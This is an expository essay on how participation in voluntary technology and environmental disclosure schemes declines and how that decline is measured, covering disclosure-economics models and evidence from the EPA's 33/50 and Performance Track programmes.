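# Participation decay in voluntary technology transparency schemes

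## Voluntary disclosure schemes and how their decline is measured

In a voluntary disclosure scheme, a sponsor such as a government body, industry association or research group asks companies to publish specified information or report on a pledge, without legally requiring them to. Governments have run voluntary programmes since the mid-1980s, most heavily in environmental policy, and sponsors have since set up similar schemes for self-driving vehicles and artificial intelligence. Coglianese and Nash (2016), in *Motivating Without Mandates*, put the number of voluntary environmental programmes at perhaps 200 in the United States and more than 300 in the European Union. Many of these involve more than disclosure, since members may also promise to cut pollution or save energy, but they have existed long enough for researchers to study who joins and who stays.

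Researchers usually classify voluntary environmental programmes by who sets the terms. In a public voluntary programme, a government agency sets them and invites firms to join. In a negotiated agreement, government and industry bargain over them, occasionally producing a binding contract. In a unilateral programme, a trade association or group of firms sets its own terms. Brouhle, Griffiths and Wolverton (2004), in *The Use of Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policymaking in the U.S.*, found that most American schemes were public voluntary programmes, the majority designed by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), while negotiated agreements were more common in Europe. Who sponsors a programme affects how far outsiders can trust the sponsor's account of its results. Harrison, in *Challenges in Evaluating Voluntary Environmental Programs*, compares a trade association that evaluates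 its own programme to students who grade their own exam after writing the questions.

In return for joining, a company typically gets technical information, public recognition, the right to use a logo or, less often, some relief from inspections and paperwork. The obligations are light. According to Mazurek, in *Government-Sponsored Voluntary Programs for Firms*, most EPA initiatives asked participants to sign a non-binding letter of agreement and imposed no sanction on those who withdrew. A company that broke the terms lost only the right to claim the benefits of membership. Harrison cites a 1997 European Commission study of 137 voluntary agreements, of which 118 did not require firms to report monitoring results and 47 did not require any monitoring. A company can therefore be a member in good standing of some schemes while publishing nothing. The literature calls this symbolic participation,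 meaning membership without the actions or reports expected of members.

### Publishing once, keeping a record, reporting on a pledge

Disclosure schemes differ in how often the sponsor expects to hear from a company, and the difference determines what decline looks like.

In a publish-once scheme, a company meets the sponsor's request in full by issuing a single document. One example is the Voluntary Safety Self-Assessment for self-driving vehicles, sponsored by the US vehicle safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA anticipates one document per company in a three-year period, according to its *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements*. The document stays accurate only while the product and the company remain unchanged. Because no further report is due, no company is ever late, and the number of participants can rise for years while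 the documents age.

In a live-record scheme, the sponsor maintains a database, map or web page and participants supply the entries. One example is AV TEST, the online map of automated vehicle trials that NHTSA launched in 2020. NHTSA let each participant decide how involved to be and how much to disclose. If an entry has not changed for a year, the trial may still be running as before or may have ended months ago. A reader cannot tell which unless the entry shows when the company last confirmed it.

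In a repeated-report scheme, a company makes a pledge and then reports on it at intervals. AI companies have signed safety pledges since 2023, but the largest and most orderly example is the UN Global Compact, whose members commit to ten principles on human rights, labour, the environment and corruption. Its *Integrity Measures Policy* requires each business to submit a progress report between 1 April and 31 July every year. If a business misses the deadline, the Compact changes its status on the website from "active" to "non-communicating", and removes it if it has still sent nothing by 31 December.

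Decline is easiest to measure in schemes with repeated reports, because each missed report can be dated. However, the Compact states that it has neither the mandate nor the resources to monitor or measure its participants' performance, so an on-time report shows that a company filed it, but not whether the company did what it pledged.

### Headcount, coverage, updating and content

Headcount is the number of organisations a scheme lists as members on a given date. Coverage is the share of eligible organisations that are members. Updating is whether members' information is up to date, and current coverage is the share of eligible organisations that are members with up-to-date information. Content is what the reports contain, such as how many of the requested topics a company addresses and whether it includes unfavourable facts. Exit is a member's departure from the list.

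Participation decay is a fall over time in a scheme's number of participants, coverage, frequency of updates or content. A claim that a scheme has decayed is incomplete without the measure used, because the measures can move in opposite directions.

In a hypothetical scheme, 40 companies are eligible at launch. Twenty join, and each files its information when it joins. Three years later, the industry has grown to 60 companies and the scheme has 24 members, 8 of which have current information.

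| | At launch | Three years later |
|---|---|---|
| Eligible companies | 40 | 60 |
| Headcount | 20 | 24 |
| Coverage | 50% | 40% |
| Members with current information | 20 | 8 |
| Current coverage | 50% | about 13% |

The sponsor can truthfully announce that membership has grown by 20%, even though up-to-date information on current practices is available for only 8 of 60 companies.

If the sponsor now strikes off the 16 members whose information is out of date, headcount drops from 24 to 8 and coverage from 40% to about 13%, which looks like a collapse. Current coverage does not change, because the public has as much up-to-date information as before. Something similar happened at the Global Compact in 2016. *UN Global Compact Silently Expels More than 2,300 Non-Business Participants* (Rasche, 2016) compared two consecutive monthly bulletins and found that the number of non-business members,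 mostly charities and associations, fell 44%, from 5,332 in October to 2,983 in November. Under the Compact's rules, these organisations had failed to report over about three years, so the real decline happened well before the headcount fell. Rasche welcomed the removals as a sign that the Compact took its rules seriously, but criticised its earlier reliance on "growth by numbers".

A shrinking industry produces the reverse pattern. If mergers and bankruptcies reduce the eligible companies from 40 to 15 and the members from 20 to 12, headcount falls by 40% while coverage rises from 50% to 80%.

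The average content of disclosures can fall without any company reporting less. If 20 original members each address 10 of 12 requested topics and four newcomers address only 4 each, the average drops from 10 topics to 9, although no original member has changed anything. One remedy is to follow the same organisations throughout. Harrison describes an analysis of Canada's pollutant inventory, to which facilities must report by law, that separated "continuous reporters" from the rest. Total on-site releases fell by 30% between 1993 and 1998, while those of facilities that had reported every year fell by 37%, because part of the total came from facilities that had entered the inventory late. This method leaves out genuinely new entrants, and in a voluntary scheme it would also leave out every company that had stopped reporting, which is often the group of most interest.

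### Why a raw member count misleads

Sponsors publish headcount more readily than any other figure, but it needs the most care. The first reason, as the invented example shows, is that a count has no denominator, so it can rise simply because the industry grows. The denominator can also be very large. Coglianese and Nash note that Performance Track, the EPA's flagship recognition programme, had about 575 members at its peak in 2008, out of hundreds of thousands of facilities that might have joined. For a scheme open to nearly any business in the world, such as the Global Compact, coverage is so small, and the number of eligible companies so uncertain, that measuring coverage is of little practical use. Updating among members is then a more informative measure.

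Companies that have gone silent or closed also stay on lists until the sponsor removes them. The UN Global Compact's strategy for 2026 to 2030 refers to "over 23,000 participating companies". After the reporting deadline of 31 July 2026, the Compact's *Non-Communicating Participants* page showed 4,825 members without a current report. The two figures may not cover exactly the same population, but they suggest that roughly a fifth of the membership was overdue. The Compact at least publishes both numbers and clears its list every January, whereas a sponsor that sets no reporting deadline has no obvious occasion to remove anyone.

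Participation counts can also be out of date. The EPA's *Partnership Programs* page listed 11,294 partners as of 2000 and still showed that number after the agency had described its figures as "a bit dated". Mazurek's chart of participation in the same family of programmes gives 13,055 for 2000, but that figure is a projection from the trend between 1991 and 1996. Joining the two sources into one series would show a decline that never occurred.

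Finally, a sponsor may change its definition of what it is counting. The EPA Office of Inspector General, in *Voluntary Programs Could Benefit from Internal Policy Controls* (2007), examined a jump in the number of voluntary programmes that the agency reported, from about 75 in December 2003 to 133 in November 2005. EPA staff told the inspectors that the number had not increased significantly, and that the agency had widened its definition. When the inspectors asked the EPA's offices for lists of their national programmes in 2006, most asked how to define one. Membership counts can be distorted in the same way. A sponsor that begins to count subsidiaries separately, or to include supporters who have signed nothing, will report growth in a year when no new company has joined.

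### Three kinds of exit

A scheme that grows from 20 companies to 24 may have gained four and lost none, or gained ten and lost six. Net figures can hide a lot of turnover. The UN Global Compact's undated *Delisted Participants* page shows a running total of 19,165 removals, not far below the Compact's current business membership.

Companies disappear from a scheme for reasons that mean different things. Exit by business failure occurs when a member goes bankrupt or shuts down the relevant line of work, which is evidence about the industry more than the scheme. Exit by choice occurs when a company that is still eligible decides to stop, which is evidence about whether membership is worth the trouble. Closure by the sponsor ends participation for all members, including any who wanted to continue. A sponsor can also close a scheme only to new members. The EPA did this in 2003 with Project XL,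 which granted firms regulatory exemptions in exchange for superior environmental performance, after companies had complained that negotiations averaged more than 20 months.

Counting bankruptcies as exits can make a scheme's exit rate much higher. Suppose six of a scheme's 20 original members have left, four through bankruptcy and two by choice. The overall exit rate is 30%, but only two of the 16 companies that survived left, or 12.5%.

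In practice the categories are hard to separate. The UN Global Compact's *Non-business application handbook* gives several grounds for removal besides misconduct: the participant asked to withdraw, it merged or ceased to exist, its parent company took over the commitment, or it failed to report. When a parent takes over, the subsidiary leaves the list but the parent's report still covers it, so the number of participants falls with little or no loss of coverage. Failure to report is the most ambiguous ground because it includes companies that lost interest or collapsed without telling anyone, so an analyst has to check whether each company still exists.

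### The selection problem

Members differ from non-members before they join, so simply comparing the two groups does not show what a scheme caused. If members of a safety disclosure scheme publish more than other companies in the industry, the scheme may have persuaded them to do so, or it may have attracted companies that were already writing such material for customers and investors and gained some credit by posting it in one more place.

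The environmental programmes give good reason to take the second possibility seriously. Coglianese and Nash report that joiners tend to be larger than non-joiners, to release more toxic chemicals and to face more regulation. In Green Lights, an EPA programme to promote energy-efficient lighting, 593 of 2,308 participants were companies that made, sold or installed lighting products, according to a government audit that Mazurek summarises. These companies, about a quarter of the membership, would probably have installed efficient lighting without the programme.

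This error can make a scheme look more or less effective than it is. Where a scheme offers only recognition, companies that have already borne the cost are the most likely to join, so a simple comparison with non-participants overstates the effect. Harrison, drawing on research into subsidised energy conservation, sets out an argument that subsidies have the opposite result, because they attract participants who would otherwise have done less than average. Most disclosure schemes pay nothing, so overstatement is the more likely problem. Selection also affects who leaves. If the companies with the least to report leave first, the average quality of the remaining reports will rise while the scheme is losing members.

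Any correction requires information about companies outside the scheme, which sponsors often do not gather. Coglianese points out in *Rethinking the Value of Voluntary Environmental Programs* that the EPA never collected trend data on emissions and resource use by non-members of Performance Track, so it could not show that the programme had led to improvements that companies would not have made anyway.

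Where the data exist, some researchers estimate how likely each company was to join, given its size, industry and other traits, and then use that estimate to adjust the comparison of outcomes. Brouhle and colleagues describe this two-stage method. Others match each member with a non-member that had a similar probability of joining and compare the pairs. *Evaluating Voluntary Climate Programs in the US* (Morgenstern, Pizer and Shih, 2007) and *Evaluating the Effectiveness of Voluntary Programs* (Wolverton, Griffiths and Wheeler, 2016) both use this approach, though matching can account only for differences that researchers can observe.

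## Why a company would disclose without being made to

Companies that join a voluntary scheme differ from those that stay out, so an explanation of participation has to cover who finds joining worthwhile and what would change their minds. Economists and political scientists have developed three main explanations. Companies may disclose because their audience takes silence as a bad sign, because joining reduces the chance of a costly law, or because members share a good reputation that outsiders cannot use. One company may have all three motives, but each motive weakens for a different reason, and each would lead different members to leave first.

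### Silence as bad news

The simplest version of the disclosure argument implies that companies need no encouragement to disclose. Grossman (1981), in *The Informational Role of Warranties and Private Disclosure about Product Quality*, considered a seller who knows a product's quality and buyers who do not. In his example, a box can hold anything from 0 to 100 apples, and the seller may put any true statement on the label or leave it blank. A seller with three apples would earn more by writing "at least three" than by leaving the label blank, so a buyer who sees a blank label can conclude that the box is empty. By the same reasoning, a box marked "at least six" holds exactly six. A seller who expects buyers to think this way does best by stating the true number.

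Economists call this result unravelling, because the best sellers leave the silent group first and the next best follow. Smith's Stanford teaching slides, *Disclosure and Financial Markets Lecture 8*, illustrate it with student grades spread evenly from 2.0 to 4.0. If only students with 3.8 or more reveal their grades, an employer will expect a silent student to have about 2.9, the average of the rest. Every student between 2.9 and 3.8 then gains by revealing their grade. When they do, the average among the silent drops to 2.45, so the silent students above 2.45 gain by revealing theirs, and the process continues until only students with the lowest grade stay silent.

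Milgrom (1981), in *Good News and Bad News*, reached the same conclusion for a salesman who may withhold any of the data he holds about a product but may not misreport it. If the buyer can tell when something is missing, the buyer's best policy is what Milgrom calls "extreme skepticism", or assuming that the missing item is very unfavourable. The salesman's best reply is to reveal everything.

These results depend on strong assumptions: sellers cannot lie, because anyone can check their statements afterwards at no cost; disclosure is free; and buyers know that the seller has the information and work out what silence implies. Grossman said explicitly that many statements do not meet these conditions. Anyone can weigh a diamond, but nobody can easily verify a doctor's claim to be the best in the world, since the claim does not specify what "best" means. Much of what companies write about safety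 is more like the doctor's claim.

If the premises held, even a tiny reward for being thought better would lead nearly every company to disclose from the start and keep disclosing, because disclosure would cost nothing. The strength of public interest would hardly matter. Most voluntary programmes have few members, which shows that at least one premise usually fails, and how participation changes over time depends on which one.

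### When disclosure has a cost

Jovanovic and Verrecchia both kept the assumption that companies tell the truth but added a cost of disclosing. This cost may be the expense of producing and verifying the information, or the advantage it gives competitors. For a safety report, it would also include legal review and the risk that a plaintiff's lawyer quotes the report in court. *Discretionary Disclosure* (Zhu, 2015) summarises Verrecchia's version, in which a manager sets a quality threshold and releases only information above it.

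A small model shows how the threshold arises. Suppose that companies' quality runs evenly from 0 to 100. The audience rewards each point of quality that it believes a company to have with a weight *w*, which stands for how much customers, investors and journalists care. Disclosure costs every company the same amount, *c*. If all companies below some threshold *T* stay silent, the audience will assume that a silent company has the average quality of that group, *T*/2. A company exactly at the threshold is indifferent between the two courses, so its reward for disclosing, less the cost, equals its reward for saying nothing:

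*wT* − *c* = *wT*/2, and therefore *T* = 2*c*/*w*.

With *c* = 15 and *w* = 1, the threshold is 30 and 30% of companies stay silent. If attention halves to *w* = 0.5, the threshold rises to 60 and 60% stay silent.

| Weight on quality (*w*) | Cost of disclosure (*c*) | Share of companies silent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15 | 30% |
| 0.5 | 15 | 60% |
| 0.5 | 7.5 | 30% |
| 0.3 | 15 | 100% |

In the second row, coverage falls from 70% to 40% purely because people care less. No company has become worse, the cost has not risen, and the sponsor has changed nothing. The third row shows that only the ratio of cost to attention matters, so a sponsor can offset the loss of half its audience by halving the work of reporting. The last row follows from Smith's general condition that nobody discloses once the cost, measured in points of quality, reaches the gap between the best company and the average one,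 which is 50 points here.

The decline also speeds up. If attention falls by 10% a year from *w* = 1, the silent share rises only from 30% to about 33% in the first year. It reaches about 51% after five years and 86% after ten, and the last participant drops out during the twelfth. Someone who assessed the scheme after two years would see a modest dip and could easily underestimate the later decline.

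The model assumes that quality is evenly distributed, that all companies face the same cost, that disclosures are truthful, and that the audience draws the right conclusion from silence. It also assumes that each company decides only once, to benefit its present reputation. Changing these assumptions changes the results, sometimes by a lot. Suppose the weakest half of the industry improves or goes out of business, so that quality runs from 50 to 100. With *c* = 15 and *w* = 1, the threshold becomes 80 and 60% of the remaining companies stay silent, because the audience knows that no company scores below 50 and has little reason to punish silence. Participation can therefore fall as an industry matures and its quality rises.

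The audience may also be more trusting than the model assumes. If people assume that a silent company is average, with a quality of 50, a company gains from disclosing only if it scores above 50 + *c*/*w*. The silent share is then 65% at full attention and 80% at half attention. With such an audience, participation would start low and then decline more gently.

Smith notes that for some distributions of quality, more than one threshold satisfies the condition. The same cost and level of interest can then support either high or low disclosure, and participation could in principle drop from the higher level to the lower because beliefs about silent companies had changed. Smith also proves that no company is worse off, and some are better off, in the outcome with less disclosure, so companies would have little reason to resist such a shift.

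A similar calculation applies to updating. Suppose a company's audience still gives it full credit for a report published three years ago. A new report would earn credit only for the improvement since then, so with *c* = 15 and *w* = 1 the company will publish one only if its quality has risen by more than 15 points. If its quality has fallen, it does better to leave the old report in place. The incentive to update returns only if the audience grows suspicious of old reports.

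Jovanovic (1982), in *Truthful Disclosure of Information*, concluded that a free market produces more disclosure than is socially optimal, and found no support for making it mandatory. According to the abstract, the results seem to depend on special features of the model, particularly the assumption that companies cannot misrepresent their quality. The conclusion applies better to a seller proving quality to a buyer than to safety information, which may also be useful to regulators, other companies and people who never buy the product.

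Evidence on the size of disclosure costs comes mostly from finance. Liu-Watts estimated these costs from companies' one-year-ahead earnings forecasts and found positive costs for about two in ten of the firms that made at least one forecast. For the median firm in that group, the cost was about 2% of the previous year's assets, a large sum, and there was some evidence that it reflected information useful to competitors. Earnings forecasts differ greatly from safety reports, but the estimate suggests that costs vary widely between companies, whereas in the simple model every company has the same cost.

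Competition affects both whether companies disclose and what they disclose. In the research Smith reviews, much depends on whether good news for a company is also good news for its rivals. Evidence of a technical lead is good news for the company and may discourage rivals from expanding, so the company has two reasons to publish it. Evidence of strong demand for a product that many companies could sell may attract more competition, which is a reason to keep quiet. On this logic, a company would readily announce that its system performs well but be more reluctant to explain a method that others could copy.

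### When the audience cannot interpret silence

Companies may also stay silent when disclosure is free if the audience is unsure whether they have anything to disclose. If some companies really have no information, a company with bad news can pass for one of them. Milgrom had mentioned this possibility without exploring it, and *Disclosure of Nonproprietary Information* (Dye, 1985) developed it to explain why managers withhold facts that would move the share price without affecting the company's future earnings.

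If a share *p* of companies has nothing to disclose, the condition in Smith's slides implies that informed companies stay silent when their quality, on the same scale of 0 to 100, is below 100 × √*p*/(1 + √*p*). The total share of silent companies is then √*p*. If a quarter of companies have nothing to disclose, half of all companies are silent, and half of those are hiding a score below about 33. If only one company in a hundred has nothing to disclose, 10% are silent, and nine in ten of those are hiding something.

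In this version the weight *w* drops out of the calculation, so fading attention alone would not reduce participation. Participation depends instead on how much the audience knows about companies' internal work. If everyone knows that every serious developer runs a certain safety test, silence about the results becomes harder to excuse, and disclosure should rise. Disclosure should fall if companies begin to close programmes or change their business, because outsiders would no longer know who is still active and silence would be easier to explain.

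Smith suggests using the cost model where managers clearly have the information, and Dye's model where disclosure costs are minimal and investors cannot tell whether the information exists. By that test, the cost model suits basic facts about the operations of a company that runs vehicles on public roads, since nobody doubts that the company has them. Dye's model suits more specialised facts, such as the results of an internal test that the company may not have run.

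Both models have trouble explaining why managers often volunteer bad news. Smith cites research showing that standard voluntary disclosure models cannot account for how often they do so in earnings forecasts. Managers may want a reputation for candour, or fear lawsuits if they delay. Both motives depend on managers being watched over a long period, so they too should weaken when the audience stops watching.

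Milgrom also considered a buyer who can take in only some of the salesman's data. In one equilibrium, the salesman reports the most favourable items up to that limit. The buyer expects this and assumes that the rest are no better than the weakest item reported. In such a setting, every company could participate while still reporting selectively.

### Forestalling a law

Another motive is regulatory threat, the prospect that a binding rule will follow if voluntary action falls short. Segerson and Miceli (1997), in *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection*, modelled a regulator and a polluter who bargain over a voluntary agreement, knowing that legislation may follow if they fail. They developed the argument in *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (1998). The company compares the cost of the agreement with the cost of the law multiplied by the chance that the law will pass.

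Suppose that a law would cost a company 100 and has a 40% chance of passing, and that joining a voluntary scheme would remove that risk. The company should join if the scheme costs less than 40. If the chance of a law falls to 10%, it should join only if the scheme costs less than 10. A scheme costing 15 is therefore worth joining in the first case but not in the second. If joining only halves the risk, the scheme is worth half as much in each case.

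The threat of a law can come from citizens as well as from a regulator negotiating with the company. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett (2000), in *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare*, modelled companies that clean up voluntarily so that citizens have less reason to organise and lobby for a law. In that model a company has to do only enough to deter the lobbying, which may be much less than the law would have required.

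When a law would cover a whole industry, every company benefits if it fails to pass, including those that did nothing to prevent it, so each would prefer that others do the work. *Voluntary Agreements with Industries* (Dawson and Segerson, 2000) found that when an industry must meet a collective emissions target or face a tax, a sub-group of firms still has an incentive to participate. Suppose ten identical companies face a law with an expected cost of 30 each, and they can avert it by meeting a target that costs 100 in total, shared among those who take part. If four take part, each pays 25, and none gains by leaving, because the other three would each have to pay more than 30 and would abandon the target.

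Four participants pay 25 each, which is less than the 30 that each expects the law to cost. If one left, the other three would have to pay about 33 each and would give up, and the law would follow, so all four have a reason to stay. A group of five is less stable because any one of them can leave and rely on the other four. The scheme therefore settles at four of the ten companies. If the expected cost of the law fell to 15, at least seven companies would have to take part to keep each share below 15. If it fell below 10, meeting the target would not be worthwhile even with all ten taking part, and the scheme would collapse.

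This result depends on each participant being essential. Most disclosure schemes have no collective target, and a legislature is unlikely to act because one company out of forty fails to publish a document. The threat of regulation should therefore work best in small industries, where each absence is easy to notice, or among a few large companies that expect lawmakers to judge the whole industry by them.

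The threat of legislation also depends partly on the companies. *Voluntary Agreements under Endogenous Legislative Threats* (Glachant, 2003) models both the strictness of the threatened law and its probability as outcomes of a process that includes lobbying. A company that can lobby cheaply against a bill has less need to join a scheme to stop it. If the bill passes, the law replaces the scheme and the motive disappears, so participation may end because the sponsor got what it wanted.

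Some evidence counts against the view that companies join voluntary schemes mainly for fear of new statutes. In *Promoting Self-Governance via Public Recognition*, Coglianese and Nash describe American voluntary programmes as a response to political limits on further regulation. Almost no new environmental legislation had passed since the early 1990s, yet by the mid-2000s the EPA had created dozens of such programmes. If fear of new statutes were the main reason for joining, companies would have had little reason to join in this period. This evidence is not conclusive, because the EPA continued to write rules under older laws, and agencies may create programmes when legislation is stalled even if companies have little reason to join them.

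### A reputation that members share

Avoiding a law benefits members and non-members alike, but a sponsor can also offer benefits to members only. The political scientists Aseem Prakash and Matthew Potoski based their club account on such benefits in *The Voluntary Environmentalists* (2006) and later work. A club good is something from which an owner can exclude outsiders, and which one member can enjoy without leaving less for the others, such as an uncrowded swimming pool. In a voluntary programme, the main club good is the reputation attached to its name or logo.

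The EPA's Performance Track offered companies both recognition and regulatory relief. According to Coglianese and Nash, members received a certificate, a listing on the programme's website and coverage in trade journals. The EPA also gave them low priority for routine inspections and relaxed some reporting and permit requirements. In return, they had to stay in substantial compliance with the law and commit to four measurable environmental goals of their own choosing. Another EPA programme offered no such relief. Innes and Sam (2008) quote its assurance that participation was "enforcement neutral", so recognition was a more important reason to join.

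In the club account, the audience recognises the logo but does not examine each member, whereas in the disclosure models people read each company's report and judge it separately. Each member therefore benefits from the group's average reputation, whatever its own record, and its conduct affects how much the other members benefit.

Suppose a scheme's 20 members have an average quality of 80, while the 80 companies outside it average 40. Membership then adds 40 points to a company's perceived quality. If 20 outsiders averaging 40 join, the members' average drops to 60 while the remaining outsiders still average 40, so the benefit of membership falls to 20 points. If companies need a benefit of more than 30 points to justify belonging, membership is no longer worthwhile, even though the original members have done nothing differently and the scheme has doubled in size. The companies with the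 best records have the most reason to leave, because they are the most likely to have other ways of proving their quality, and each departure lowers the average further.

The audience may take years to notice that a programme's members perform no better than other companies. Performance Track kept its prestige inside the EPA under several administrators, although Coglianese and Nash found no evidence that its members systematically outperformed similar facilities. New members can also make a programme more valuable, especially early on, when its logo becomes better known by appearing on more products. A programme may therefore gain from growth at first and lose from it later. Prakash and Potoski classify programmes by how strict their conditions for joining and staying are, and place Performance Track in the strictest group. Strict conditions protect the shared reputation but reduce membership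 somewhat.

The shared reputation also depends on the sponsor. Performance Track began in 2000 under the Clinton administration and remained a flagship under George W. Bush, but the EPA disbanded it in 2009 under Barack Obama. Its members all lost their certificates and privileges together. If a sponsor merely stops promoting a scheme, the effect can be similar but slower.

### How decline would look under each account

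The accounts imply different timing, different early leavers and different effects on the companies that remain.

| Account | What sets off decline | Who leaves first | Likely shape |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disclosure with a cost | Attention fades, or reporting becomes more expensive | The weakest participants | Gradual, then faster |
| Regulatory threat | A law becomes unlikely, or passes | Companies with the least to fear from a law | Sudden, close to a political event |
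| Club | Weak newcomers dilute the reputation, or the sponsor withdraws | The strongest members | Growth first, then a spiral, or an abrupt end |

The order in which companies leave is the most useful clue to why they were disclosing. In the worked example of costly disclosure, halving attention drives out companies with scores between 30 and 60, so the average quality of participants rises from 65 to 80 while coverage falls. In a diluted club, the average falls each time a good member leaves. When companies disclose because of a regulatory threat, a company's quality need not affect its decision to leave. The best evidence in that case is that many companies stop reporting at about the same time, after an event such as an election or the defeat of a bill.

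These patterns are harder to see in a publish-once scheme, because a company that has lost its motive simply never replaces its old document and still counts as a participant. Timing also can't separate the two explanations when their triggers coincide. A serious accident, for example, may raise public attention and the prospect of a law in the same week, and both may fade a year later. An analyst would then have to look at who left. If the weak reporters left first and the companies with the most to lose from a law stayed, cost and attention would better explain the departures.

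## Which companies joined two US environmental programmes

Two EPA programmes provide unusually good evidence on who joins a voluntary scheme and what happens afterwards. The 33/50 programme (1991 to 1995) asked companies to release less of certain toxic chemicals. Performance Track (2000 to 2009), the EPA's flagship recognition programme, admitted individual sites, such as factories, that the agency judged well managed.

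### What 33/50 asked of companies

The programme took its name from its two targets. The EPA wanted releases of 17 toxic chemicals, including benzene, lead and mercury, to fall 33% below their 1988 level by the end of 1992 and 50% below it by the end of 1995. According to Mazurek, a company had only to send the EPA a letter saying it was willing to cut its releases to join, and could then cut as much or as little as it liked. Even so, Innes and Sam (2008), in *Voluntary Pollution Reductions and the Enforcement of Environmental Law*, report that more than 82% of participants set themselves specific targets.

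In early 1991 the EPA invited the 509 companies with the largest releases of the 17 chemicals. Together they accounted for over three-quarters of total releases. (Other accounts put this first group at 555 or 600.) The EPA invited another 4,534 companies that July and kept adding more until 1995. In all, it invited 10,167 companies, and 1,294 accepted. Those 1,294 were only about 13% of the companies invited, but they had produced 58.8% of the targeted releases in 1990.

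By March 1994, the EPA had invited more than 8,000 companies and nearly 1,200 had joined, or just under 15%, according to Arora and Cason (1994) in the magazine *Resources*. By the end, membership had risen by about a hundred, but the share of invited companies that had joined had fallen by about two percentage points because the EPA kept inviting more companies.

Researchers can study 33/50 because companies already had to report their releases by law. In 1986, two years after a gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people, Congress required American manufacturers to report their releases of more than 320 chemicals every year. The EPA publishes the figures in a database called the Toxics Release Inventory, which covers both participants in 33/50 and companies that never joined, and goes back to before the programme began. Because participants were legally required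 to keep reporting, researchers can use the programme to study whether companies kept acting on a pledge, but not whether they would have kept publishing voluntarily.

### What predicted joining

Company size mattered in every study. Arora and Cason examined more than 7,000 invited companies, 1,100 of which had joined. Companies with more employees, larger releases and a wider range of chemicals were the most likely to join. Participation was also higher in industries that spent heavily on advertising or research. Companies with higher profits seemed more likely to join, but the effect was not statistically significant. Companies whose releases were large relative to their sales were sometimes less likely to join, probably because cleaning up would have cost them more for each dollar of revenue.

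Arora and Cason took the advertising result as a sign that companies joined to please environmentally minded customers. According to Innes and Sam, Arora and Cason (1996) and Khanna and Damon (1999) also found that green marketing and exposure to legal liability played a part. Innes and Sam tested both motives, along with several others, on 325 manufacturers for which they had financial and environmental records. They used a probit model, which estimates how each trait changes the probability of joining while holding the others constant. They found no support for either motive. Companies that sold goods directly to consumers were no more likely to join than other companies.

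Companies with a history of trouble with regulators were more likely to join. In 1989 and 1990, inspectors enforcing clean air law visited future participants an average of 13.5 times, compared with 2.6 times for other companies. About 42% of future participants had faced an enforcement action, compared with 10% of the rest. Participants were also much larger, averaging about 34,000 employees compared with 5,000, but the pattern held after Innes and Sam controlled for size and industry. They estimated that a recent enforcement action raised the probability of joining by 12 percentage points.

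Their explanation is that companies expected inspectors to be more lenient with participants, although the EPA had officially said they would not be. Later inspections and enforcement fit this explanation. Innes and Sam estimate that by 1995, joining had reduced inspections of a company's plants by 26% to 37%, depending on the model, and the likelihood of an enforcement action by 44%. Arora and Cason had looked for such leniency and found none. Of 23 companies that the EPA fined under toxic substances law in 1993, eight were 33/50 participants, and those eight paid the highest fines. But this is weak evidence because it rests on only eight fines, and participants were generally the largest polluters. Innes and Sam, by contrast, followed 1,257 plants over seven years.

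Innes and Sam also found some evidence that the threat of regulation led companies to join. Companies were more likely to join if their plants were in states where the Sierra Club, a large environmental group, had more members per resident, and a campaign for stricter laws was therefore more likely to succeed.

Other data make the enforcement result less certain. In *Sensitivity Analysis*, a supplement to their main paper, Vidovic and Khanna (2011) compared 197 participating companies with 171 non-participants. Companies that might have to help pay for cleaning up contaminated land under the federal Superfund law were much more likely to join, as Innes and Sam also found. But inspections and enforcement actions had no statistically significant effect of their own. All these measures rise with the scale of a company's polluting operations, so a statistical model cannot easily separate their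 effects.

The effect of being invited is also hard to separate from the effect of size. Arora and Cason report that participation reached 60% at one point among the first group of companies, which the EPA consulted extensively. It was below 15% among the roughly 6,000 companies that the EPA invited later and contacted much less. In Vidovic and Khanna's model, the volume of a company's releases no longer predicted joining once they accounted for whether the company was in the first group. Because the EPA had chosen that group for its large releases, this does not prove that persuasion mattered more than size, but some apparent corporate enthusiasm may have been a response to personal attention from a regulator.

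Critics suspected that companies joined because they had already made most of the cuts. The studies conflict on this too. In Innes and Sam's sample, future participants had cut their releases by 18.5% between 1988 and 1990, compared with 35.5% for the others, so the joiners had more left to cut. Among Vidovic and Khanna's companies, the joiners had made larger cuts than the others before the programme, both in pounds and relative to their remaining releases.

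### Whether joining reduced pollution

The EPA announced that companies had met both targets a year early. It counted reductions at every company that reported to the inventory, including those that had not joined the programme, and measured from 1988, three years before the programme began. The General Accounting Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, criticised both choices. According to Mazurek, releases in 1994 were 51% below their 1988 level but only about 27% below their 1991 level.

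Between 1990 and 1996, releases fell by 59.3% at participating companies and by 42.9% at the rest. If the two groups would otherwise have followed the same path, joining could explain at most the gap of about 16 percentage points. That assumption is doubtful because the groups differed so much. International rules to protect the ozone layer were also forcing companies to phase out two of the 17 chemicals.

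Using company-level participation data, Khanna and Damon estimated that the programme had reduced releases by less than 19%. In an early version of their work, which Innes and Sam cite, Vidovic and Khanna argued that the effect vanished once the analysis allowed for time effects, which are changes that affect all companies in a given year, such as a recession or a new law. If releases are falling everywhere, an analysis that ignores this can attribute to the programme a decline that would have happened anyway.

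Innes and Sam allowed for time effects and still found a reduction equal to more than 45% of participants' average releases in 1990. Between 70% and 85% of the reduction came in 1992, the first full year after most of these companies joined. Companies may have made the easiest cuts at once, or they may have already planned the cuts when they signed up, although Innes and Sam included a statistical correction for that kind of selection.

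The two later studies used data on individual plants, and their results conflict. Bi and Khanna (2012), in *Reassessment of the Impact of the EPA’s Voluntary 33/50 Program*, found that participating plants cut their releases significantly faster than others between 1988 and 1995, and that the effect weakened when they used company-level participation instead. (Bi's co-author is Madhu Khanna, who also worked with Damon; Vidovic's is Neha Khanna.) Vidovic and Khanna found no statistically significant effect at plant level, even when they modelled participation as Bi and Khanna did.

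Company-level and plant-level data give different estimates of a programme's effect because a company could choose which of its plants took part. Suppose a company has ten equal plants and enrols four, which cut releases by 40%. The other six cut them by 20%, the same as plants elsewhere. A plant-level study compares 40% with 20% and finds an effect of 20 percentage points. A company-level study counts all ten plants as participants, so it finds an average cut of 28% and an effect of only 8 points.

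Plant-level data can also mislead. If managers apply what they learn at the enrolled plants to the other six, a plant-level study counts those six as non-participants and understates the programme's effect. If managers enrol plants they already intended to clean up, the study overstates the effect.

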